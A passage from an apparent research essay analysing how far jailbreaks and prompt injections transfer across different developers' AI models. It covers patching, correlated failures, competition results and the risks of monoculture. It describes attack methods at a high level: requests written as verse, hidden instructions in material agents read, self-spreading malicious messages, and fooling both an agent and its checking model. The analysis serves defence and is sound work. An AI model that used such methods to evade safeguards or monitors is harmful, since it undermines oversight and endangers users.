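| The first to patch shares its fix, and each of the others needs 3 more days on average | 6 days | 8 days | 12 days |
| Everyone waits for one common fix, which takes 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |

The fastest developer to patch largely determines how long a jailbreak works on all five developers' models, so a single slow company hardly changes the first column, but it greatly extends how long the jailbreak works on at least one developer's models. Two developers that never patch could represent open-weight models. If three of the five never patched, the jailbreak would work on a majority of developers' models forever.

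Copying fixes can help or hurt. If every company tries to fix the problem and the first to succeed helps the others, the jailbreak soon stops working almost everywhere. But if four companies wait for the fifth, or all five buy the same filter from one supplier, the jailbreak works on all five products for five times as long as it would if each company patched independently.

The six-day figure assumes that the developers' patching times are irregular. If each developer took exactly 30 days, the jailbreak would work on all five models for 30 days. If testing a fix took at least 10 days and the rest of the work took 20 on average, the jailbreak would work on all five for 14 days and on at least three for about 26. Companies rarely publish how long their fixes take, so the 30-day figure is only an illustration.

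Attackers also keep finding new jailbreaks. Suppose they find one that works on all five products about once a month, at random times. With independent patching, there would be a working jailbreak for all five about 18% of the time, and one for at least three about 54% of the time. If the developers shared their fixes as in the table, there would be one for at least three only about 23% of the time, but still one for all five about 18% of the time. Fast patching limits how long each jailbreak lasts, but developers have to remove the underlying weaknesses to make jailbreaks less common.

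### Why separate defences can fail together

The calculations above assume that developers decide independently how and when to patch. Even if they do, their defences may fail on the same inputs. Software engineers found the same problem with separately written programs in the 1980s, when some hoped to make critical systems safer by running several of them and taking a majority vote.

In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that idea. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple missile-defence problem. The researchers ran each program on a million random inputs. The programs were very reliable individually, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce. On two inputs, eight programs failed at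 once. The students tended to make mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

A year earlier, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained mathematically why this happens. Let $\theta$ be the chance that a randomly chosen, independently built program fails on a particular input. It is high for difficult inputs and low for easy ones. The chance that two such programs both fail on a random input is then

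$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\theta]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is how often the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so any variation in difficulty makes the programs fail together more often than independent failures would.

The same calculation applies to the two filters that each miss 5% of jailbreaks. Suppose one jailbreak in ten is hard, and each filter catches every easy jailbreak but misses half of the hard ones. Each still misses 5% overall. But any jailbreak that gets past the first filter must be hard, so it has a 50% chance of getting past the second. That is ten times the overall miss rate, even though the companies have shared no data, code or staff.

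Chang and colleagues found something similar in 150 models without filters, where some jailbreak templates were strong against every model. This is probably the best argument for premise 4. It also weakens the link between shared training and shared jailbreaks, because the difficulty of the problem causes the shared jailbreaks.

Filters with similar designs could share more weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues tested two text classifiers of different sizes and the probe on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts. All three had learned from similar synthetic data, but the two text classifiers' scores matched each other more closely than a text classifier's scores matched the probe's. Combining the two text classifiers improved security a little, while combining one with the probe improved it a lot. These results come from one company, but they suggest that if two companies both fine-tune language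 models on synthetic conversations, their filters may miss many of the same jailbreaks, and that a different kind of filter would help even if the training data were similar.

Anthropic has published its general method, so others can copy it, but it keeps some details and most of the data private. Nothing public shows how similar other companies' data is. There is weak evidence that a filter trained on text from one developer's model works poorly on text from another's. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, trained a detector on answers from a small Qwen model. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.95 at identifying harmful answers from a larger Qwen model but only 0.52 on answers from Google's Gemma. If this held for commercial filters, companies would have to train their own. But the detector only counted words and phrases,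 and the models were tiny.

Cooperation on security also makes defences more alike. Poireault reports that Anthropic has drafted a common framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for judging the severity of jailbreaks. If companies also exchange examples of attacks, they will all train their filters on the same reported attacks and may all miss kinds that haven't been reported.

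Copying the fix itself carries a larger risk. Suppose an attacker rewrites a jailbreak after all five developers have patched it, and the new version has a 20% chance of getting past any one patch. If the patches fail independently, it gets past all five about 0.03% of the time and past at least three about 6% of the time. If all five developers use the same patch, it gets past all of them 20% of the time. Real patches would fall in between, because a rewrite that is hard for one filter to recognise is probably hard for the others.

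Developers could keep much of the benefit of sharing by exchanging examples of the attack and building their own fixes. *Rapid Response* suggests that one example is enough to start. Each company would begin work immediately, and a rewritten jailbreak would have to get past five different fixes. But if the jailbreak works because the models have conflicting goals, or because they understand disguised requests that their safety training never covered, the models would still share the same underlying weakness despite having five different filters.

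## Has transfer between developers' models risen since 2023?

Nobody has measured the trend directly by repeating the same test on several developers' then-current models from 2023 to 2026. Large one-off tests, mostly from 2025 and 2026, show that one prompt can still break most developers' models and that resistance varies widely between developers. But these tests used different attacks, judges and settings, and few report which attacks broke which models.

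In 2023, Zou and colleagues developed attacks on open-weight models that also jailbroke commercial ones. Gupta and colleagues cite this as a prominent case of transfer. In 2024, Meade, Patel and Reddy replied in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* that such attacks transferred poorly to models trained on preference data. Researchers therefore disagree about how much transfer there was at the start. The Zou and Meade papers both studied strings of mostly meaningless text found by a program, while the later tests mostly used readable prompts.

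### Requests written as verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from nine developers. They wrote 20 harmful requests as poems by hand and had a DeepSeek model turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety benchmark into verse. They gave each model each prompt once. Three open-weight models judged the responses by majority vote, and people checked a sample of 600.

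When the 1,200 benchmark requests were written in prose, their average success rate ranged from 1.8% on OpenAI's models to 21.9% on Mistral's. Verse raised the average for every developer, to between 5.2% (Anthropic) and 72.0% (DeepSeek), and widened the gap between the lowest and highest rates from 20 points to 67. The judges could count a response as unsafe merely because the model engaged with the request, so some of these successes may have been useless to an attacker.

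The hand-written poems are more informative about sharing, because the paper lists how many of the 25 models each one broke. Two poems each broke 21 models, the weakest broke 6, and the average was 15.5. One prompt is therefore enough to break 80% of the models for the requests in the two strongest poems, so SAR at 80% coverage is 1/25 for those requests, the lowest possible value. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano withstood every poem, so none broke all 25 models.

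The same figures also give a rough estimate of how closely the models' failures are related. Let $c$ be the number of models that a poem breaks, and $p_i$ the share of poems that break model $i$. If the models failed independently, the variance of $c$ would be the sum of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over all models. Any variance beyond that comes from models failing on the same poems. Dividing the excess by its largest conceivable value gives an average correlation between two models' failures:

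$$\bar\phi = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)-\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_{i\ne j}\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}} = \frac{16.75-3.59}{73.6} \approx 0.18$$

The variance is nearly five times what independent failures would produce, so the models' failures are clearly related, but the correlation of 0.18 is low. The average poem would break 15.5 models even if the correlation were zero, because the average model failed on 62% of the poems. Verse therefore seems to work on so many models mostly because many are weak against it, and only a little because they fail on the same poems.

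Random variation between responses and mistakes by the judges both lower the estimated correlation, while including several models from the same developer probably raises it. The subject of the poems also matters, as each of the six about cyberattacks worked on at least 17 models. There is no equivalent figure for 2023, so 0.18 could be a rise or a fall.

Models from one developer can differ as much as models from different developers. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b failed on 13 of the 20 poems, while its GPT-5 failed on 2. Bisconti and colleagues used each company's default safety settings and didn't separate the effects of training from those of external filters, so either could explain the gap.

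### One prompt on older and newer models

The closest thing to a time series comes from a single jailbreak template. In September 2025, an independent researcher working on another safety project came across a prompt into which almost any harmful request could be inserted. The researcher did not publish the template, began reporting it to developers that month, and later tested it with 179 requests on 23 models from seven developers, not including OpenAI. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the responses with the StrongREJECT rubric, and only a perfect score counted as a success.

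The table compares an older and a newer model from each of six developers, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum.

| Developer | Older model | Success rate | Newer model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | 98.3% | V4 Pro | 99.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.1% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 99.4% | Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.6% |
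| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | Kimi K3 | 20.1% |
| xAI | Grok 4 Fast | 17.3% | Grok 4.5 | 0% |

The template worked over 95% of the time on five of the six older models but on only one of the newer ones. (The single success on Muse Spark was probably a judging error.) Transfer between developers' models clearly fell for this prompt.

This doesn't show that transfer fell in general. The researcher kept and refined the template because it worked on three of the four leading models tried in 2025, so it was bound to look strong against models from that period. Some developers then had months to fix the problem. An attacker in 2026 would write a new prompt, but nobody tested an equally good 2026 prompt on the models in both columns.

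Such comparisons are also difficult because a developer may strengthen a product without changing its name, as xAI seems to have done with Grok 4. The researcher remembers it as one of the models that broke most reliably in autumn 2025, but in the later test the template worked on it only 11.2% of the time. If the researcher had run the full test in 2025, the older column might have shown six developers with very high rates.

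The researcher also removed the template's six components one at a time. Removing one of them cut the success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 98 percentage points, but the template still worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 47% of the time. Five of the six components were very important for the template's success on at least one model, and the important components differed between models.

A jailbreak can work on several developers' models without exploiting a weakness they all share, because it may combine a different attack for each. If attackers get better at combining attacks, jailbreaks that work across developers could become more common even as models' weaknesses become less alike.

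### Counting jailbreaks and hours

Timm and colleagues tested 1,500 prompts on four companies' models and counted a response as a success only if all three automated evaluators passed it. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, this method counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. The main results probably understate how often attacks worked, but these errors are unlikely to explain why they found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

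We can't tell from these totals how many jailbreaks work on both Grok and Gemini. Of the 500 prompts an expert composed, 385 were universal over requests on Grok and 231 on Gemini, so between 116 (385 + 231 − 500) and 231 were universal on both. If the two models' failures were unrelated, about 178 would be. The correlation between their failures could therefore be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.51. The team gives examples of individual techniques, some of which raised success rates on both models and in every area of misuse, while others helped only in some cases.

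The zeros for Claude and GPT don't mean these models are immune. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. But these developers' safeguards have probably improved. In 2025 the same organisation, FAR.AI, found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025). FAR.AI did not yet have its standard set of 1,500 prompts, so that result can't be compared directly with the zeros.

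The UK government's AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 leading AI systems and measures how much expert effort a jailbreak takes. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says this was a rise from minutes to several hours.

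AISI also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but this doesn't show that jailbreaks transfer between systems. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this testing, Davies explains that a universal jailbreak is a method that reliably gets a model to help with harmful processes that take many interactions. AISI's finding would be true even if each system had a different universal jailbreak that worked on no other system.

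A jailbreak that works on every developer's models has to work on the most resistant one, so finding it takes at least as much effort as breaking that model. If the best-protected model now takes hours to break instead of minutes, jailbreaks that work on every developer's models have probably become harder to find for the same kinds of request. An attacker who is satisfied with breaking most developers' models doesn't have to break the most resistant one.

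### Prompt injection

The best data on transfer come from two public competitions, but they mostly cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The agent fails if it obeys this text instead of treating it as information. Complying with a harmful request is a different failure, so a model could be good at resisting one kind of attack but not the other.

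Gray Swan AI ran the first competition in March and April 2025, with AISI among the sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces and succeeded over 62,000 times. Automated judges first decided whether attempts had succeeded, and government experts could review those decisions on appeal.

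This competition mixed the two kinds of attack. Direct attacks, typed into the chat, succeeded 5.7% of the time on average, while hidden instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time. The direct attacks most like ordinary jailbreaks, which sought prohibited content such as malicious code, succeeded 4.8% of the time. Many of the other direct attacks tried to make an agent break a workplace rule, such as a ban on opening other patients' records.

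The organisers then tried attacks made for one model on the others. Models from the same company tended to have similar weaknesses, and attacks that had beaten resistant models transferred best. In early 2025, one reusable direct attack worked in 58% of the scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and in 33% on both Meta's Llama 3.3 and Cohere's Command-R.

Dziemian and colleagues describe the successor, which covered only hidden instructions. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, it also had to keep the agent's final message from revealing the attack. A program usually checked the action, and a language model judged the message. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

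Afterwards, the team reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The table gives the main results of the transfer matrix.

| Model the attacks had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on the other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

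Attacks that beat Opus, the most resistant model, therefore usually beat the others too. Many of these attacks failed on Opus when the team tried them again, and they worked about as well on the other models as on Opus. In the rerun, only 16% of all the attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with at least 44% of those that had beaten Opus.

But there are only 44 of these attacks, and the published ranges don't show whether any single one worked on every model. If each attack had an independent 60% chance of working on each of the other 12 models in the competition, the expected number that worked on all 12 would be 44 × 0.6¹², or about 0.1. If the same attacks tended to work on every model, the number could be as high as 19. Participants could also adapt attacks between models, which may have inflated these rates.

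One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single person with a good template can therefore produce much of the apparent evidence that models share weaknesses.

None of the jailbreak tests can confirm the pattern in the matrix. No prompt in the FAR.AI test was universal on the two most resistant models, and the withheld template didn't break the newer Claude models. Bisconti and colleagues found one poem that broke GPT-5 mini and two that broke GPT-5, but their tables don't show which other models those poems broke.

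### What each test can measure

| Test | Attack | Models | Size of test | Spread between models or developers | Measure of universality it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisconti and colleagues | Jailbreak | 25 from 9 developers | 1,200 converted requests and 20 poems per model | 5.2% to 72.0% by developer, for converted requests | Share of models that one prompt breaks, and a rough average correlation |
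| Withheld template | Jailbreak | 23 from 7 developers | 179 requests per model and setting | 0% to 100% by model | Number of developers whose models one fixed prompt breaks |
| Timm and colleagues | Jailbreak | 7 from 4 developers | 1,500 prompts | 0 to 385 universal jailbreaks by model, for expert prompts | Universality over requests on one model |
| AISI | Jailbreak | Over 30 systems | Not given | 40-fold difference in effort between two models | Universality over requests on one system |
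| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Both kinds | 22 from 8 developers | About 1.8 million attempts | Claude models were the most resistant | Conditional transfer between pairs of models |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Prompt injection | 13 from 9 developers | About 272,000 attempts | 0.5% to 8.5% by model | Conditional transfer between pairs of models |

The two competitions seem the most comparable, but their success rates can't be compared fairly because the second had different models and scenarios and usually required the attacker to conceal the attack. The trend also depends on which figures are used. Hidden instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time in the first competition, while the overall rate in the second was 3.2%. But the 27.1% appears to count successes per session rather than per attempt. Dividing all 62,000 successes in the first competition by all 1.8 million attempts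 gives 3.4%, almost the same as in the second.

Attack success rates on Gemini 2.5 Pro depend heavily on the test. Attackers in the second competition succeeded 8.5% of the time, and 45% of the selected attacks worked in the rerun. The converted verse worked 66.7% of the time, the withheld template 95.5%, and the hand-written poems 100%. These figures could look like a steep rise or a steep fall for a single model, depending on the order in which they are presented.

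A model's reasoning setting also affects how often a jailbreak works. With reasoning set to high, the withheld template's success rate fell from 99.4% to 23.5% on Kimi K2.5 but rose from 91.6% to 98.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dziemian and colleagues switched reasoning off for most models, while Timm and colleagues mostly ran theirs with a lot of reasoning, so the same models could appear to share a jailbreak in one study and not in the other.

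Even scores that one organisation publishes regularly may not be comparable over time. The security company F5 regularly updates its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), which rank many developers' models. Between two editions, the scores of three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models fell by 11 to 18 points. Open-weight models like these don't change after release, so the test probably changed.

### Are developers moving together or apart?

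Jailbreak success rates probably vary more between developers now than in 2023. That year, Wei and colleagues' attacks worked on over 96% of harmful requests to models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. By July 2026, none of FAR.AI's standard jailbreaks worked on either company's flagship, but hundreds worked on two rivals' flagships. The withheld template's success rate was above 95% on five of six older models but ranged from 0% to 99.4% on newer ones. Without DeepSeek, though, the range for newer models is 0% to 34.1%, and most developers seem to be converging on better protection.

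In the most controlled comparison, Timm and colleagues used the same prompts to test two successive models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, only about two weeks apart. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and their successors had no universal jailbreaks, while Grok 4.5 had more than Grok 4.3 in the random search. The gap between companies therefore didn't close with the new models, but one pair of models per company is too little to show a trend.

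Differences in ability don't explain the gap in failure rates well. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.31) between a model's score on difficult science questions and its failure rate, and with only 13 models, that correlation could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on those questions but failure rates of 8.5% and 4.8%. Bisconti and colleagues found that a model's developer predicted its vulnerability better than its size or ability did. These findings favour the view that each company's own safety work matters a great deal, even if companies share training data.

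But a wider gap in success rates doesn't mean transfer has fallen. Better safety training could even raise the conditional transfer rate. As the most resistant model improves, only very strong attacks beat it, and those usually beat other models too.

Dziemian and colleagues' matrix shows how large this effect could be. Within a single competition, attacks taken from Qwen3 VL had transfer rates between 0% and 64%, while those taken from Claude Opus 4.5 had rates between 44% and 81%. If a 2024 study had used a source model like Qwen3 VL and a 2026 study had used one like Claude Opus 4.5, transfer could seem to have risen sharply even if only the source model had changed.

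### A series that could settle the question

The existing programmes weren't designed to measure a trend in transfer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that before FAR.AI's leaderboard, companies usually compared each model's safeguards with those of its predecessor and described the results in their own terms. FAR.AI plans to test new models as they appear, but also to revise its methods from time to time. Gray Swan hopes to hold its competition every quarter, with new scenarios each time. Updating a test keeps it difficult, but the organisers would need to repeat part of the old test to make the results comparable over time.

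A better design would cross attacks from different years with models from different years:

| | Models from 2025 | Models from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks developed in 2025 | First measurement | Do old attacks still transfer? |
| Attacks developed in 2027 | Do new attacks also break old models? | Second measurement |

If the new attacks transferred better than the old ones even between the 2025 models, attackers had improved. If they transferred better only between the 2027 models, the models' weaknesses had probably become more alike. Testers would have to spend the same amount of time in both years, use the same judge, and choose source models that were similarly hard to jailbreak. They would also have to publish the result of every attack on every model, including the failures.

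Open-weight models are the easiest to start with because researchers can keep exact copies. Closed models have to be tested while they are still available, and only their developers can provide them without filters. Gray Swan already has part of the first row, since it stored 4,700 selected attacks from the 2025 competition and could run them on new models. But because all of those attacks had succeeded at least once, rerunning them could measure changes in conditional transfer but not in the correlation between models' failures.

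## What shared weaknesses would cost

Researchers can't yet say whether different developers' models are becoming more alike in their weaknesses, and it isn't obvious how bad that would be. People often compare identical software to a field planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. The comparison fits some kinds of harm well, but for other kinds, having a variety of models is more dangerous.

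### One dominant operating system

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) distinguished redundancy from diversity when they wrote about Microsoft Windows, which then ran on almost all personal computers. A spare computer helps if the first one breaks down at random, but a spare with the same flaw will fall to the same attack, so protecting against that attack takes a different kind of computer. The paper's publisher was a trade association that had warned about Microsoft's monopoly since the 1990s.

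The report's greatest concern was cascades, in which each infected computer infects others. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread quickly because the next computer was likely to have the same vulnerabilities as the last. The report therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

One of its co-authors, Schneier (2010), later described three flaws in the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. First, the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of the more than a billion computers it could have infected, because computers with the same operating system still had different firewalls, antivirus programs and settings. Second, diversity is expensive, and experts may protect one system better than less expert staff protect two. Third, two systems are far less diverse than a species with millions of genomes,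 and an attacker can enter a mixed network through its weakest part. Schneier still thinks monoculture is dangerous, but considers it more important to protect the systems people already have.

### Firms that choose the same algorithm

A shared system can do harm even if nobody attacks it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes two firms that take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, both firms will choose the algorithm even though their hires would be better on average if neither did.

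For example, suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. When a firm ranks them itself, each pair in the wrong order halves the probability of that ranking. The algorithm is slightly more accurate, so each such mistake multiplies the probability by 0.46. It puts the best candidate first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for a firm's own ranking. Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, the average combined value of their hires is 2.472, compared with 2.483 if neither does. This is because the second firm to hire has to take the next name on a list that may already have misled the first, whereas its own ranking would have been independent of that list.

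The loss in this example is tiny, but AI companies could face the same incentive. If one supplier sold the best filter against jailbreaks, each company might sensibly buy it, even if the companies as a group would be safer using a mix of slightly worse filters.

Raghavan later co-wrote a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan first reply to the worry that if every firm uses the same algorithm, anyone it rejects will never find work. They argue that firms can't all hire the same person, so most have to go further down the list. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, 10 people will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm.

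This reply doesn't apply to security, because nothing limits how many models one jailbreak can break. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that some fields lack such a limit. They note that the same actor could win every film award, though they expect award shows to differ to keep their audiences. AI companies have less reason to make their weaknesses different, since customers can't easily see them.

Their discussion of gaming is more relevant. A candidate games an algorithm by raising their score without becoming a better candidate, and a single algorithm gives everyone the same target to study. A jailbreak is similar because it makes a harmful request look acceptable without making it harmless.

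Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many algorithms by averaging their scores, so that fooling one of them achieves little. In their simulations of hiring, a shared combination chose slightly better candidates than separate algorithms did, and both beat a single ordinary algorithm that every firm used. The idea carries over to filters, and Anthropic's combination of a probe with a text classifier is a small example. But a combination that every company used would have the same drawback as a shared patch. Running many filters also costs more, and if any one of them can block a request, they will block more harmless requests.

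### Sharing only some of the parts

AI companies mostly share ingredients rather than whole systems. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems with common parts fail the same people. For $k$ systems, they compare how often all of them fail the same person with how often that would happen if their failures were independent:

$$H = \frac{P(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail})}{\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(\text{system } i \text{ fails})}$$

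If two systems each fail 10% of people and both fail 4%, then $H$ is 0.04 / 0.01, or 4. A value of 1 means the systems fail together as often as they would if their failures were independent.

In one experiment, the team trained simple models on US census records to predict, for example, whether a person has a job or health insurance. Some models learned from the same people's records, and others from separate sets of records from the same source. Models trained on the same records usually had a higher $H$, although the two groups were almost equally accurate. The difference in results shrank as the datasets grew, so for AI companies with enormous datasets, using exactly the same documents may matter less than using the same kind of documents.

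The results for shared models were mixed. The researchers trained models to recognise whether celebrities in photos were wearing earrings or a necklace. The models trained from scratch on the celebrity photos had the highest $H$, although the researchers had expected models built on CLIP, a general image model, to fail on the same photos most often. They suspect that the models trained from scratch picked up quirks of the photo collection, and that CLIP's broader training kept the others from doing so.

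How a developer adapts a shared model also matters. In a test with a language model called RoBERTa, $H$ was highest when the researchers left the model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it. They also tried one method that changes all of the model's weights and one that keeps 99.92% of them, and these gave about the same $H$. The number of shared weights is therefore a poor guide to how many failures two products share. (All these tests measure ordinary mistakes, so they don't show how the systems would respond to an attacker.)

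Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain when shared data makes common failures unavoidable. Suppose a kind of example makes up a share $p$ of the source, and a dataset has $n$ examples. The chance that the dataset contains none of that kind is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If one example in 10,000 is of a given kind, a dataset of 10,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none. Every model trained on that dataset could then have the same gap, and training more models on the same data wouldn't fix it. Reducing the chance to 1% would take about 4.6 times as much data.

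If a model fails because of random choices during training, training it again can help. If each run had an independent 20% chance of failing on an input, all five of five runs would fail only 0.03% of the time. Jailbreaks probably have both shared causes, such as gaps in a common safety dataset, and random ones, such as the differences Chang and colleagues found between exact repeats of a training run.

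### Five models and one attack

Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of working on each of five models. If the models fail independently, the attack has a 41% chance ($1 - 0.9^5$) of working on at least one and a 0.001% chance ($0.1^5$) of working on all five. If the models always fail together, both chances are 10%.

Real models are somewhere in between. The middle column of the table shows a case where one attack in five is strong and works on each model half the time, independently of whether it works on the others, while the other four attacks never work. The overall success rate on each model is still 10%.

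| | Independent failures | A few strong attacks | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one model fails | 41% | 19% | 10% |
| At least three fail | 0.9% | 10% | 10% |
| All five fail | 0.001% | 0.6% | 10% |
| Average number that fail | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that an attack that works on one model works on another | 10% | 50% | 100% |

An attack breaks half a model on average in all three columns. Diversity makes it less likely that many models fail together but more likely that at least one fails, so whether it helps depends on how many models must fail to cause harm.

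### A person who needs only one model

Someone looking for instructions to build a weapon needs only one model to comply. If an attack has a 10% chance of working on each model, trying it on five models will succeed at least once 41% of the time if their weaknesses are independent, and 10% of the time if they are identical. Schneier makes the same point about mixed networks, which attackers can enter through any part.

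Most of the difference disappears when the person tries more attacks. With 20 unrelated attacks, the person succeeds almost every time against the diverse models and 88% of the time against the identical ones.

The weakest model usually matters more than whether weaknesses are shared. If $p_i$ is the chance that an attack works on model $i$, then

$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; P(\text{at least one fails}) \;\le\; \sum_i p_i$$

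Suppose the attack works 90% of the time on one model and 1% of the time on each of the other four. The chance that it works on at least one of the five is between 90% and 94%, however closely the models' failures are related. DeepSeek V3.2 rarely refused anything in RefusalBench, so a person who could use it would hardly need a jailbreak.

This reasoning assumes that any of the models could give useful help. If only the most capable one could, attackers would use the others mainly for practice. If its developer banned users after a single suspicious request, an attacker who had prepared a jailbreak on an open-weight model would get one attempt on the capable model. According to the last row of the table, that attempt would succeed 10% of the time with independent failures and 100% with identical ones. Shared weaknesses therefore help attackers who need a particular well-guarded model more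 than attackers who can use any model.

### Many businesses and one attack

Suppose that 1,000 businesses use AI agents to handle email and payments, with 200 businesses on each of the five models. An attacker sends all of them the same message with hidden instructions. On average, the message works on 100 businesses' agents in every column of the table. If each affected business lost the same fixed amount of money, the average total loss would also be the same in every column.

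But the damage may grow faster than the number of victims. If customers could switch to other businesses as long as most still worked, serious disruption would require at least three of the five models to fail. The chance of that is 0.9% with independent failures, but 10% both with identical failures and in the middle column, so diversity can lose this benefit even when weaknesses aren't identical. Every business failing at once is still much less likely in the middle column than with identical failures.

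Diversity helps even more if broken agents pass the attack on. Suppose each one sends the malicious message to $c$ others, and a share $s$ of all agents are vulnerable to it. Early in the outbreak, each round of new victims is larger than the last by a factor of

$$R = c\,s$$

If $c$ is 4 and every agent is vulnerable, each round is four times as large as the one before. If the message works on only one of the five models, $R$ is 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. It then reaches about five agents in total, or 1 / (1 − 0.8), for each one the attacker breaks directly. The 50% limit proposed by Geer and colleagues would give an $R$ of 2, so the attack would still spread, but it couldn't reach more than half of the agents.

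Two businesses that use the same model are unlikely to fail in exactly the same way because their agents have different instructions, permissions and data, much as the computers that avoided the Storm worm had different settings. But these differences don't stop every attack. In the prompt-injection competition, a single template worked in about half of the scenarios.

### One model checking another

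Developers increasingly use one model to check another's work, for instance to look for security flaws in code. This works better when the two models have different weaknesses, because harm occurs only if both fail.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adapts Eckhardt and Lee's formula to this case. Let $b(x)$ be the chance that the first model makes a mistake on task $x$, and $t(x)$ the chance that the checker misses it. The chance that a mistake escapes both is

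$$P_{\text{escape}} = \mathbb{E}[b(x)]\,\mathbb{E}[t(x)] + \mathrm{Cov}(b(x), t(x))$$

The covariance is positive if the checker tends to miss mistakes on the same tasks where the first model tends to make them. If both averages are 10%, the escape rate is 1% when the covariance is zero, but 10% if both models always fail on the same tenth of the tasks.

A less accurate checker can be the better choice if its errors are unrelated to the first model's. If the first model errs in 10% of cases, a checker that misses 20% of those errors at random lets through errors in 2% of cases. A checker that fails in only 10% of cases, but the same ones as the first model, catches none of the errors, so five times as many get through.

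To measure this, Ghanem proposes that testers give the checker some of the first model's own mistakes and some that they planted independently. If the checker misses 40% of the first model's mistakes but only 10% of the planted ones, it misses them four times as often as it would if the two models were independent.

Buying the checker from another company may not be enough, because both companies may have trained their models on much of the same public code. Goel and colleagues found that models from different developers give similar wrong answers on exams, which raises the same concern. Ghanem recommends also using other kinds of tools, such as programs that test code automatically or mathematical proofs that it works. These tools have their own gaps, but they don't inherit the weaknesses of a language model.

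An attacker can deliberately try to fool both an AI agent and a second model that checks the agent's actions. If both models read the same malicious web page, a single hidden instruction might fool both. How often the agent is fooled then matters less than how often an attack that fools the agent also fools the checker.

### What defenders gain

Shared weaknesses also make the discovery of a jailbreak more useful to defenders. In the five-model example, if the models' failures are independent, a jailbreak that works on one company's model has a 10% chance of working on another's, so a report about it would usually be irrelevant to the second company. If their failures are identical, the jailbreak works on all five models and the report is relevant to every company.

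Suppose five companies' testing teams each have an independent 20% chance of finding a particular jailbreak before attackers do. If all five models have the weakness and the companies share their findings immediately, each company has a $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, chance of learning about it before attackers do. A company working alone would have a 20% chance. But attackers can share discoveries too, and a warning helps only if the other companies can fix the problem before attackers use it.

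Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination in hiring is easier to trace to a single algorithm than to many algorithms that interact. An attack on many businesses should likewise be easier to trace if their agents all use one model.

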